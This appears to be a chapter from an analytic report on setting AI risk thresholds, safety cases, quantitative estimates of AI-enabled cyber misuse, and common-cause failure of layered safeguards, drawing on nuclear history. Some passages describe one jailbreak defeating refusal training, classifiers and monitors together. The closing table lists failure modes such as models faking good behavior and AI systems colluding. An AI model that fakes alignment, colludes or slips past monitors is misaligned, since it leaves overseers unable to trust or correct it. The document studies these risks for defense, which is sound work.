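Kress could assume that a regulator would set the criteria, but AI researchers have had to ask what a criterion should look like and who has the authority to choose it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make the fullest proposal in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold, their term for such an acceptance criterion, might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

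Supporters of risk thresholds argue that setting one in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They add that if the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons use the same unit, such as expected deaths, a company can divide its safety spending consistently between the two risks. They also argue that a threshold, unlike a fixed list of safeguards, leaves the company free to find cheaper or better ones.

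Other industries often use two thresholds. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" by adding protection until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this scheme, an AI regulator could require a developer in the middle range to add monitoring unless the cost of monitoring was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. The structuralist has no comparable way to take cost into account.

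Anyone who writes a threshold also has to decide which harms it covers and over what period. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI regulator would face a similar choice between one limit for all catastrophic misuse and a separate limit for each kind. Koessler and colleagues consider counting harm over 12 months, but note that this could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

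Koessler and colleagues make the case for risk thresholds but advise against relying on them directly for now, because AI risk estimates are too unreliable. They recommend that a company set a risk threshold, build a risk model, and use the model to find the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable. The company then uses that level as its capability threshold and bases its decisions mainly on it. Suppose a risk model gave an unprotected frequency of 0.0001 for an AI that helps with a single laboratory step, and 0.01 for one that guides a novice through the whole process. With a target of 0.0001, the company would put its capability threshold between these two levels and require two layers above it.

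This route has a precedent in nuclear regulation. The NRC staff who proposed the goals in 2000 planned to use them to derive deterministic requirements that a plant could meet or fail, rather than write the goals themselves into the regulations.

The route loses its rationalist basis if nobody does the calculation behind the capability threshold. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when they aren't tied to a concrete scenario of harm. A developer can use a capability threshold alone to decide when to add protection, but not how much to add. Koessler and colleagues also say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and would let a company keep a capability threshold that fails the calculation if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. That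 is sensible when estimates are poor, but it gives up the firm limit Kress wanted.

Most of these proposals would have public authorities choose the threshold. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to do so. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) agrees that, in principle, regulators should set it through democratically legitimate processes. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers produce the risk estimates and regulators compare them with tolerance levels set beforehand, which would stop a company from setting the limit as well as estimating the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers policymakers and developers a template for setting thresholds but deliberately draws no red lines itself.

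Developers have mostly made the choice without stating it. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind by early 2025, so each company's safeguards implied a tolerance that outsiders couldn't see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework 0% both for stating a numerical tolerance and for consulting the public or regulators about it. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Their example was "meaningful uplift" toward a biological weapon, which identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

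### Safety cases in place of numbers

A developer that can't defend a numerical risk estimate can still write a safety case. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a numerical objective, which is that a model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. But they expect early safety cases to have looser objectives. A developer might argue only that the risk is not unacceptable, or that the model stays below a capability threshold. It could also make a comparison, as makers of self-driving cars do when they argue a car is at least as safe as a human driver. In each case the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

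For the model that could help make a biological weapon, the developer might argue that releasing it would not materially raise the chance of an attack. It could support this with three claims:

1. A novice can't get usable instructions past the refusal training and classifiers.
2. Staff will find anyone who keeps trying before that person has pieced the instructions together.
3. Outsiders can't copy the weights.

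The evidence might come from attacks by hired testers, trials with planted misuse and a security audit. The developer would also have to explain why the three claims together are enough. If a tester then found a working jailbreak, the first claim would fail, and a reviewer could see how much the argument now depended on the second.

Such an argument follows the rationalist's steps without requiring anyone to multiply probabilities. "Materially" serves as the acceptance criterion, and the reviewer compensates for uncertainty by demanding stronger evidence or another safeguard. The weakness is that two reviewers may interpret "materially" differently, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Buhl and colleagues want objectives to move toward direct measurement of risk as methods improve. Jackson and colleagues suggest that estimates from risk models could then serve as evidence within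 the argument.

Buhl and colleagues also thought that most early safety cases would argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. That argument fails once a model is that capable, and the developer must then show that its safeguards work or that the model won't misuse its own abilities. In 2024 there were no well-established methods for showing either, so the part of a safety case that would justify the number of layers was the least developed.

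In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York make a more basic criticism. They argue that work on AI safety cases takes the name from established industries but leaves out much of the practice. Much of this work focuses on the decision to release a model, which the developer defends by showing that it found no serious problem in testing. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. They warn that a safety case without that history can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

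This criticism matters for sizing layers because some layers can only be added early on. A developer that discovers just before release that it needs another layer can add a classifier, but it can't filter the training data without retraining the model. If it had estimated the risk before training, it could have compared the two options.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers identify hazards, reduce the risk of each one and record what remains. Their example is dangerous knowledge that a model picks up from its training data. The developer can't remove all of this knowledge, so it uses human feedback to train the model to withhold it. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds "deliberative alignment", another method meant to stop harmful answers that still get through. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

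This is recognizably the rationalist's third step, without the calculation. The illustration sets no limit on how much residual risk the owner may accept, and the paper predicts that many quantitative methods will work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier AI. It relies instead on the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle, partly because even a negligible chance of human extinction would make the calculated risk effectively infinite. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in the industries that already use them, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

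### Objections to relying on estimates

The 0.0001 target is an assumption that the calculation doesn't justify. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people varied, by industry and country, from once in a million years to once in a hundred billion years. This range spans a factor of 100,000, or five layers in the example, so the choice of target can matter more than all the uncertainty in the estimate. The confidence level is also a choice. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% adds one layer in both uncertain cases.

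Regulators can try to derive a risk target from the benefits of an activity. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. They argue more convincingly that companies already make these value judgments whenever they release a model, and that a stated target at least lets other people object. That is a good reason to state a target, but a calculation can't settle a dispute between people who want different targets.

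Dana Powers, then chairman of the reactor committee, had a deeper objection. He missed the January 2000 meeting, where George Apostolakis, a committee member who disagreed with him, presented his views and described him as the main advocate of the structuralist school. Powers liked to ask, "What if you're wrong?" Defense in depth is meant to protect against errors in the analysis, so he found it somewhat paradoxical to use the analysis to decide where to apply it. The AI example has this problem. Experts who distrust the risk model could put the 95th percentile at 1,000 or 10,000 times the median, which would require five or six layers, and the method provides no reason to stop there.

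Apostolakis answered that a principle based on this question is "impervious to analysis", because anyone can ask it again after every improvement in the evidence. He wanted people to name the unquantified uncertainties so that they could debate and research them. He also pointed out that Powers himself opposed imposing defense in depth on activities such as the transport of nuclear materials, where Powers thought the possible consequences were easy to bound. So even a structuralist seems to need a rough estimate of risk to decide where the fixed layers should apply.

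Identifying what is uncertain also helps a developer choose the right kind of layer. The formula treats layers as interchangeable, but a second classifier would not help if the main worry is theft of the model's weights. A rationalist therefore has to repeat the calculation for every route to harm, and Powers's question still applies to any route nobody has thought of.

The calculation can also require too few layers. If the 95th percentile of the unprotected frequency is already 0.0001, the formula requires none. Companies have an obvious motive to produce such an estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that this is easy because the process is subjective. They suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single person controls the total. This would help against one biased assessor, but if five assessors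 all worked for the company and each halved an honest figure, the product of their estimates would fall to about 3% of its true value. Outside assessors, whom Koessler and colleagues also recommend, would protect better against this.

A company can also reach a low figure honestly, by measuring only the risk that a new model adds. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose ten successive models each add 0.00009 attacks a year to the risk from the one before. Each would stay under a limit of 0.0001 on added risk, but together they would add 0.0009, nine times the limit. A rationalist can avoid this by fixing the baseline or limiting the total risk.

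At the meeting in 2000, Thomas Murley, a former head of reactor regulation at the NRC, asked Apostolakis whether he would remove a barrier like the containment if the analysis were certain enough. Apostolakis said he would, but would base the decision on everything he knew, not just the PRA. "There is nothing sacred about the containment," he said, but anyone proposing to remove it would need very good physics to convince him that the uncertainties were small. Kress replied that his own proposal would keep the containment as a matter of policy, even if the plant could meet its risk criterion without one.

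Kress's rule would keep some mitigation in place even when the risk estimate is low, but only because it adopts the structuralist's conclusion about containment. Apostolakis would require much stronger evidence, since an AI developer could drop a whole kind of protection only if it understood attackers and its own model about as well as engineers understand steam and steel.

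## How well AI risk can be estimated

Researchers have begun to develop the risk calculations that a rationalist would need, mostly for cyberattacks, where at least some records of past harm exist. The results are still rough, which structuralists see as a reason to fix the layers in advance and rationalists see as a reason to add more layers.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. In the simplest, an amateur sends phishing emails. In the most advanced, a state agency steals secrets with malware that keeps changing its form. Each model multiplies four factors:

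expected damage per year = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

In an invented example, 50 gangs each attack 20 companies a year, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. Suppose AI brings in ten more gangs, lets each gang attack 25 companies a year, and raises the success rate to 15% and the damage per successful attack to $600,000. The expected damage rises to $135 million a year, 2.7 times as much, even though no single factor grew by more than half.

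Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's probability of success by breaking it into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics. They count an attack as successful only if every step works, so they multiply the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the previous step worked. This makes the result for a long attack sensitive to small improvements in each step. If each of ten steps works 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time. If AI raises each step to 95%, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

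The researchers first estimated a baseline for each factor from before attackers used AI much, using law enforcement data, security companies' reports and case studies. No data directly link an AI model's test score to the success of real crimes, so they asked experts to estimate how each factor changes as AI improves. Experts saw the baseline value and a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. They then estimated the new value if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and every easier one. One benchmark, Cybench, has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time measures each puzzle's difficulty. The other, BountyBench, has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

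Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited did this for one scenario, in which a group extorts small companies with ransomware. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor and task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. With ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert gave 50 sets of numbers. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty in the total.

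This takes weeks or months of expert time per scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

### How far apart the estimates are

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the models' estimate of expected damage. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised it further.

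Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied. If one group's estimates of two quantities are each 70% lower than the other's, its total is about one-eleventh as large. Murray and colleagues found that the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

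In the previous section's example, a tenfold difference in risk changed the number of layers needed by one. The developer could therefore need either three layers or four, depending on whether human or simulated experts estimate the risk.

The human experts' results were also very lopsided. A minority of very high values pulled the average above the range that contained the middle half of the outcomes. The range widened as the imagined AI became more capable. Some experts gave wide ranges when their views were far from the group's, as one would hope, but others were just as confident when they disagreed with the group. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline value, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

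In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, AI seemed to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would sometimes mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the drop to the width of the estimated ranges. The baseline allowed for rare, very costly attacks, while the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges. For example, suppose a successful attack costs $1 million nine times in ten and $50 million otherwise, for an average of $5.9 million. An overconfident expert who predicts that AI will raise the cost to about $2 million, and ignores the rare disaster, doubles the estimate of the typical cost but cuts the estimated average by about two-thirds. A rationalist who accepted this result uncritically would remove protection because of the expert's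 overconfidence.

The benchmarks are also a weak point. The largest increase from the AI of October 2025 was in the phishing scenario, where the simulated experts cited AI's skill at writing personal emails. Neither benchmark tests that skill, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had to extrapolate.

The risk models leave out the effect of safeguards, which is their biggest omission for sizing layers. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can fully use the AI's dangerous abilities, because they have either beaten its safeguards or obtained an open model. Murray and colleagues could have multiplied the risk by the chance that an attacker gets such access, but left this factor out because jailbreaks still worked on the best AI models. Their totals therefore correspond to the unprotected frequency in the rationalist's formula, and a developer would still have to find the miss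 probability of every layer. The risk models also leave out any improvement in the victims' defenses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and say they published them partly so that other experts could identify where they disagree.

### Bayesian networks

Many developers treat a capability threshold as a yes-or-no test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes this practice and recommends estimating the probability of harm with a Bayesian network. In such a network, each variable is a node with a probability for each possible state, and arrows show which variables affect which.

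A network with two nodes illustrates the method. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being able to write working malware, and an attack succeeds 20% of the time if the model has this ability and 2% if it doesn't. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 7.4%. If new tests raise the probability of the ability to 90%, the chance of success rises to 18.2%. An analyst can also use the outcome of an attack to update the probability of the ability. If the analyst started at 30% and then learned that an attack had succeeded, the new estimate should be about 81% (0.06 ÷ 0.074).

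Analysts can also combine opinion and data by treating an expert's estimate as a small imaginary sample. Suppose an expert expects 20% of people to click on an AI-written phishing email, and is confident enough that analysts count the estimate as ten observations, two of them clicks. If 16 of 40 people then click in a trial, the combined estimate is 18 out of 50, or 36%. As real data accumulate, the expert's opinion counts for less.

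Each yes-or-no cause added to a node in a Bayesian network doubles the number of probabilities someone has to supply, so a node with ten causes needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Murray and colleagues also used Bayesian networks, but kept them so simple that the networks could calculate little more than total risk.

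### Bands instead of exact probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) requires less precision and covers more kinds of harm. Assessors examine a model's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths to harm forwards from what the model can do and backwards from a disaster to whatever would make it possible. Then they divide each path into steps and estimate the chance of each step. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, this would be partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to evade the safeguards.

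Assessors put the outcome into one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten. A grid then combines the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Touzet and colleagues call this kind of method semi-quantitative, and point out that the UK's National Risk Register compares pandemics and cyberattacks on a similar grid. The table shows part of the grid that Wisakanto and colleagues use.

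| Likelihood during the period assessed | 700+ deaths | 40,000+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The bands avoid false precision, but each one is wide. A scenario with 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths and a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 gets level 5, so the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from 4 to 3,500. For the worst harms, a tenfold drop in likelihood often leaves the level unchanged, so a developer could add a layer that stops nine attempts in ten without changing its score.

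The framework also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, whereas a reactor PRA adds up the scenarios' frequencies. This keeps a terrible scenario from being averaged away, but ten such scenarios score no higher than one. If assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the framework uses the highest estimate. A rationalist who then added layers to allow for uncertainty might be counting the same uncertainty twice.

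### Why reactor methods fit AI poorly

Jackson and colleagues explain why analysts cannot apply a reactor PRA directly to AI. A classical PRA requires analysts to identify most of the ways a system can fail before they start. This is feasible for a reactor because engineers designed its parts and know its operating conditions. A general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings, can give wrong answers that look plausible, and may gain abilities suddenly between versions. The harm also depends on what attackers and victims do.

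Analysts can't easily estimate a model's risk from its parts either. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast AI models with a power grid, whose risk an engineer can calculate from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. A neural network has no comparable list of components because developers train it instead of assembling it from parts with known functions. Unlike a valve, an AI system might also get around a control in a way its designers never considered.

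Jackson and colleagues list dozens of open questions from their workshop. Many involve missing data, disputes over how to structure a model, the lack of any way to validate one, or uncertainty about what it leaves out. Further research would help with some of these problems much more than others.

Records of real attacks do little to fill the gaps that capability tests leave. Reports of cyberattacks rarely record what AI contributed, and attackers seldom publish their failures. There may soon be no baseline either, because attackers who don't use AI will be hard to find. Trials that compare people with and without AI, such as Anthropic's on biological tasks, can supply some of the missing data. But as Murray and colleagues point out, nobody can run a realistic trial of state hackers attacking espionage targets, and a trial can only measure AI that already exists.

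**Disputed structure.** Two teams with the same data could build different models. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on when to use fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or other designs. Connections between inputs are particularly hard to model. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the two probabilities should rise together. A model with ten inputs has 45 such pairs, and estimating each connection can introduce as much uncertainty as it removes. Most models also describe a single moment, although defenders and attackers constantly adapt. Participants expected the field to need several models, as in climate science, and thought disagreement between them would show which assumptions matter most.

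Insurers can check a model of flood risk against past floods, but AI risk models cannot be checked this way because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Analysts can instead vary one input at a time to see how much the result changes. An error in an input matters less if the result barely changes. They can also check whether the ranking of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. These tests can show that a model is stable, but a stable model may still be wrong. Using an AI model to simulate the experts adds circularity, because the AI model then helps estimate the danger of systems like itself.

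**Completeness uncertainty** arises because a risk model covers only the scenarios somebody thought to include. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds on total risk. Murray and colleagues say that their approach cannot handle entirely new kinds of attack, and better data on the nine existing scenarios wouldn't change that. But part of the gap is due to neglect, since Ziosi and colleagues point out that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, even though established risk management already has methods for this.

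The lower bound applies only to coverage. The estimate for a single scenario can easily be too high, for instance because it assumes that every attacker has beaten the safeguards.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Nuclear PRA also began with estimates that experts distrusted. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, directed by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. The analysts studied two plants in detail, applied the results to about a hundred, and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The executive summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites, and put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction.

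Critics attacked the study at once, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group cited sparse data, weak statistics and the difficulty of estimating how often one cause disables several systems. It also found that the study was hard to follow and that the executive summary described it poorly.

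Yet the Lewis group thought the method itself was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed heavily to the risk. The group complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this, and much of the agency's attention had gone to the sudden break of a large pipe.

The NRC responded in January 1979 by withdrawing its endorsement of the executive summary. It said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, but it let its staff keep using parts of the study where the data were good enough.

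In March 1979 a routine disturbance shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The accident combined the small leak and human error that the study had warned about, and interest in PRA revived. Inquiries called for more of it, and the NRC and plant owners carried out many more in the 1980s.

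Structuralists can cite the same accident. Very little radioactive material reached the public, largely because the plant had a containment building, which regulators had required long before anyone could calculate how often a core would melt.

### Whether weak estimates justify fixed layers

A structuralist might argue that nobody can determine how much to compensate for uncertainty without a credible range for the risk, and that AI has no such range. In the developer's example, experts who disagreed about the uncertainty could ask for anything from three to six layers. The structuralist would conclude that regulators should stop calculating and prescribe the layers.

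Rationalists can reply that the extra layers are there because of uncertainty. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, argue that a lack of precise data should lead to more precaution when the stakes are high. If an event would kill 500 million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of it implies 5,000 expected deaths, and a 1 in a million chance implies 500. Strong protection seems justified in both cases. This is a good reason not to wait for better numbers before acting, but it doesn't settle how much protection is enough.

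Rough estimates can still improve the choice of layers. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the total risk poorly but did well at identifying what regulators had neglected. The people who chose the prescribed accidents also lacked reliable estimates, and their judgment had led them to concentrate on large pipes. Ignorance about risk therefore makes it harder both to write a good fixed list and to calculate how many layers are needed.

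AI risk models might already be useful for comparing safeguards. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank two safeguards in the same order. In the nine cyber models, for instance, the number of attacks per attacker was never the main reason that AI changed the risk. If this holds up, limiting how many attacks each criminal can launch would not address most of the problem. The result is tentative because simulated experts supplied the numbers for eight of the nine models.

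Rankings can be wrong too. The simulated experts sometimes judged an AI less dangerous when it could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said it could still solve all the easier ones. A ranking also compares only the scenarios on the list. It may help a developer choose which layer to add next, but it provides no reason to stop adding layers.

Touzet and colleagues found fixed (deterministic) requirements alongside probabilistic ones in all five industries they examined, including nuclear power. If weak estimates were the only reason for fixed requirements, industries should have dropped them as their estimates improved. Structuralists therefore need their other premises, about intolerable harm and protections that cannot replace one another.

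The weakness of an estimate does support a narrower rule, that a developer shouldn't use it to justify removing a layer. If a risk model omits some routes to harm, its total risk estimate may show that a safeguard stack is inadequate, but it can't show that the stack is sufficient. Jackson and colleagues similarly say that setting a risk threshold may require conservative, upper-bound estimates, while rougher ones may be enough to decide which safeguards to work on first.

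A rationalist could accept this rule, and the developer that wanted to drop its monitoring would have to keep it for now. Unlike the structuralist's requirement, the rule would lapse once the developer had a complete and tested risk model. It also wouldn't affect a developer that never installed monitoring. To require monitoring from that developer, a regulator would need either an estimate showing that the existing layers are too weak or a list of required layers that includes monitoring.

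## Unknown failures and layers that fail together

A regulator who requires monitoring expects it to catch some of what the other layers miss. It won't if whatever defeats the other layers also defeats monitoring. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, defines it as the failure of two or more parts of a plant due to a single event or cause.

Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the risk analysis leaves out. NRC guidance includes both unrecognized dangers and known ones that analysts have no agreed method for including. Unlike a common-cause failure, which happens in the plant or the AI service, completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysts know, and each can occur without the other. Engineers may know, for example, that one power cut would stop two pumps, and include it in their fault tree. Conversely, an attack that nobody foresaw may defeat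 only the classifier, and monitoring may then catch it. The worst case is a shared cause missing from the analysis, because the analysts then count several layers where there is effectively one.

### Browns Ferry and Fukushima

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks. According to an NRC account, the candle ignited a temporary foam seal around cables, and the fire spread through the room that held the cables for two reactors. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes the fire as a common cause that defeated multiple barriers. It damaged the cables of safety systems and their backups, and disabled all emergency core cooling for one reactor and most of it for the other.

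NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* records that instruments began behaving oddly about 20 minutes after the fire started. The operator shut down the first reactor at 12:51 and lost power to cooling systems three minutes later. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, lights on the control panel also gave wrong indications, so the fire impaired both the operators' equipment and their information about it. They kept the core cool by lowering the pressure and improvising with a pump that was not part of the emergency systems. Each set of safety equipment had its own pumps, but the cables ran through the same spaces, and nobody had expected a fire to affect both sets.

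At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The plant had diesel generators for this situation, and batteries that could last up to eight hours if the generators failed. Then a tsunami flooded the generators and some of the batteries. Restoring power took nine days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, and by then three reactor cores had overheated. An official quoted in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* said the tsunami bypassed several safety layers.

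Fukushima's power supply used diverse technologies (the grid, diesel generators and batteries), but all three were exposed to the same earthquake and tsunami, and the backup equipment stood where the water could reach it. Tsunamis were a familiar hazard, unlike the fire at Browns Ferry, which damaged equipment in a way nobody had expected. An IAEA mission concluded that the plant had too little defense in depth against tsunamis.

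In its 1976 report on Browns Ferry, quoted by Drouin and colleagues, the NRC was fairly optimistic that strengthening one layer can compensate "in some measure" for deficiencies in others. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, an NRC task force was more cautious, writing that unnoticed shared weaknesses set "a bound on the assurance" that any preventive layer can give. A simple calculation shows that this bound can be severe.

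### The floor under joint failure

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, compares two extreme cases for a system with ten layers that each fail one time in ten. If the layers fail independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one layer fails they all do, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the layers add no protection.

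Real stacks presumably lie between these extremes. Suppose that a fraction c of attempts gets past every layer through some shared cause, and that the layers fail independently on the remaining attempts. Then:

joint failure = c + (1 − c) × the product of the layers' miss probabilities

Adding layers shrinks the product toward zero but leaves c unchanged, so the joint failure rate can never fall below c. Eslamimehr (2026), who proposes a control system for high-risk AI called *SAGE*, proves that a developer who knows only these quantities can't guarantee a joint failure rate below c, however good each layer becomes.

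The next table applies this to the earlier example of independent layers, with an unprotected frequency of 0.1 attacks a year and a target of 0.0001. Each layer misses one attempt in ten. In the right-hand column, one attempt in 100 also gets past every layer because of a shared cause.

| Number of layers | Attacks per year, independent layers | Attacks per year, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
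| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0109 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | **0.0001** | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.00000000001 | 0.0010 |

Three independent layers meet the target. With the shared cause, the frequency with three layers is eleven times the target. Adding seven more layers reduces it by only about 9%, because it can't fall below 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is ten times the target.

To meet the target, the developer has to reduce c to at most one in 1,000 (the target divided by the unprotected frequency). Even confirming such a low figure is hard. By a standard statistical rule, testers would need about 3,000 representative attempts, with none getting past the whole stack, to be 95% confident of it. The figure could also rise after release, since an attacker who finds a way past every layer can reuse and share it.

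A new layer can lower the floor if the shared cause doesn't affect it. Suppose the shared cause is a jailbreak that defeats refusal training, the classifier and monitoring. DNA screening doesn't depend on how the customer learned what to order, so it might still miss only one attempt in ten. Adding it to the three AI layers would then cut the frequency from 0.0011 to 0.00011, almost to the target. This is a far larger reduction than seven more layers would provide if the same jailbreak also defeats them.

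### Why AI layers might fail together

Layers can fail together even if they have no part in common. In 1985, the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others, a result that Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to AI systems that write, defend and test software. For two checks:

joint miss rate = the product of their average miss rates + the covariance

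The covariance measures the extent to which attempts that are hard for one layer to stop are also hard for the other. Suppose two layers both stop the easiest 80% of attempts, and each misses half of the remaining 20%. Each layer then misses 10% of attempts overall, and 5% get past both (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), compared with 1% if their misses were independent. With four such layers, 1.25% get past all of them, compared with 0.01% under independence.

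Similarly, when Knight and Leveson had people independently write 27 programs to the same specification, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

AI layers may have much more in common than those programmers did. Ghanem notes that they may share training data, a base model, a vendor and its training methods, the surrounding software and prompts, the type of check, and the standard it applies. For example, if a developer builds its classifier and monitor from the same base model as its product, all three could mistake the same disguised request for a harmless one. If they also apply the same written policy, and it omits some dangerous activity, every layer can work as designed and still let through a request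 for help with that activity.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai looked for shared causes among methods of making AI models behave safely. They compared seven techniques:

- In human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model on the ratings.
- AI feedback replaces or supplements those people with an AI that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor teach a more capable model.
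- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then uses the combined work to train a stronger one.
- Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

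They drew seven general failure modes from the literature. For each technique, they judged whether each one would create a non-negligible chance of failure, and marked the technique as prone, not prone or unclear. They reasoned from published work and ran no experiments.

| Failure mode | Techniques prone to it |
|---|---|
| The model generalizes from its safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
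| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Further training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| The model learns early to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
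| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

Dangerous generalization affects six of the seven techniques, more than any other failure mode. Human feedback is prone to five failure modes, and AI feedback is prone to the same five plus collusion. If these judgments are right, a developer who added AI feedback to human feedback would still be exposed to all five. Debate and representation engineering share only dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They knew of no leading model trained through debate, however.

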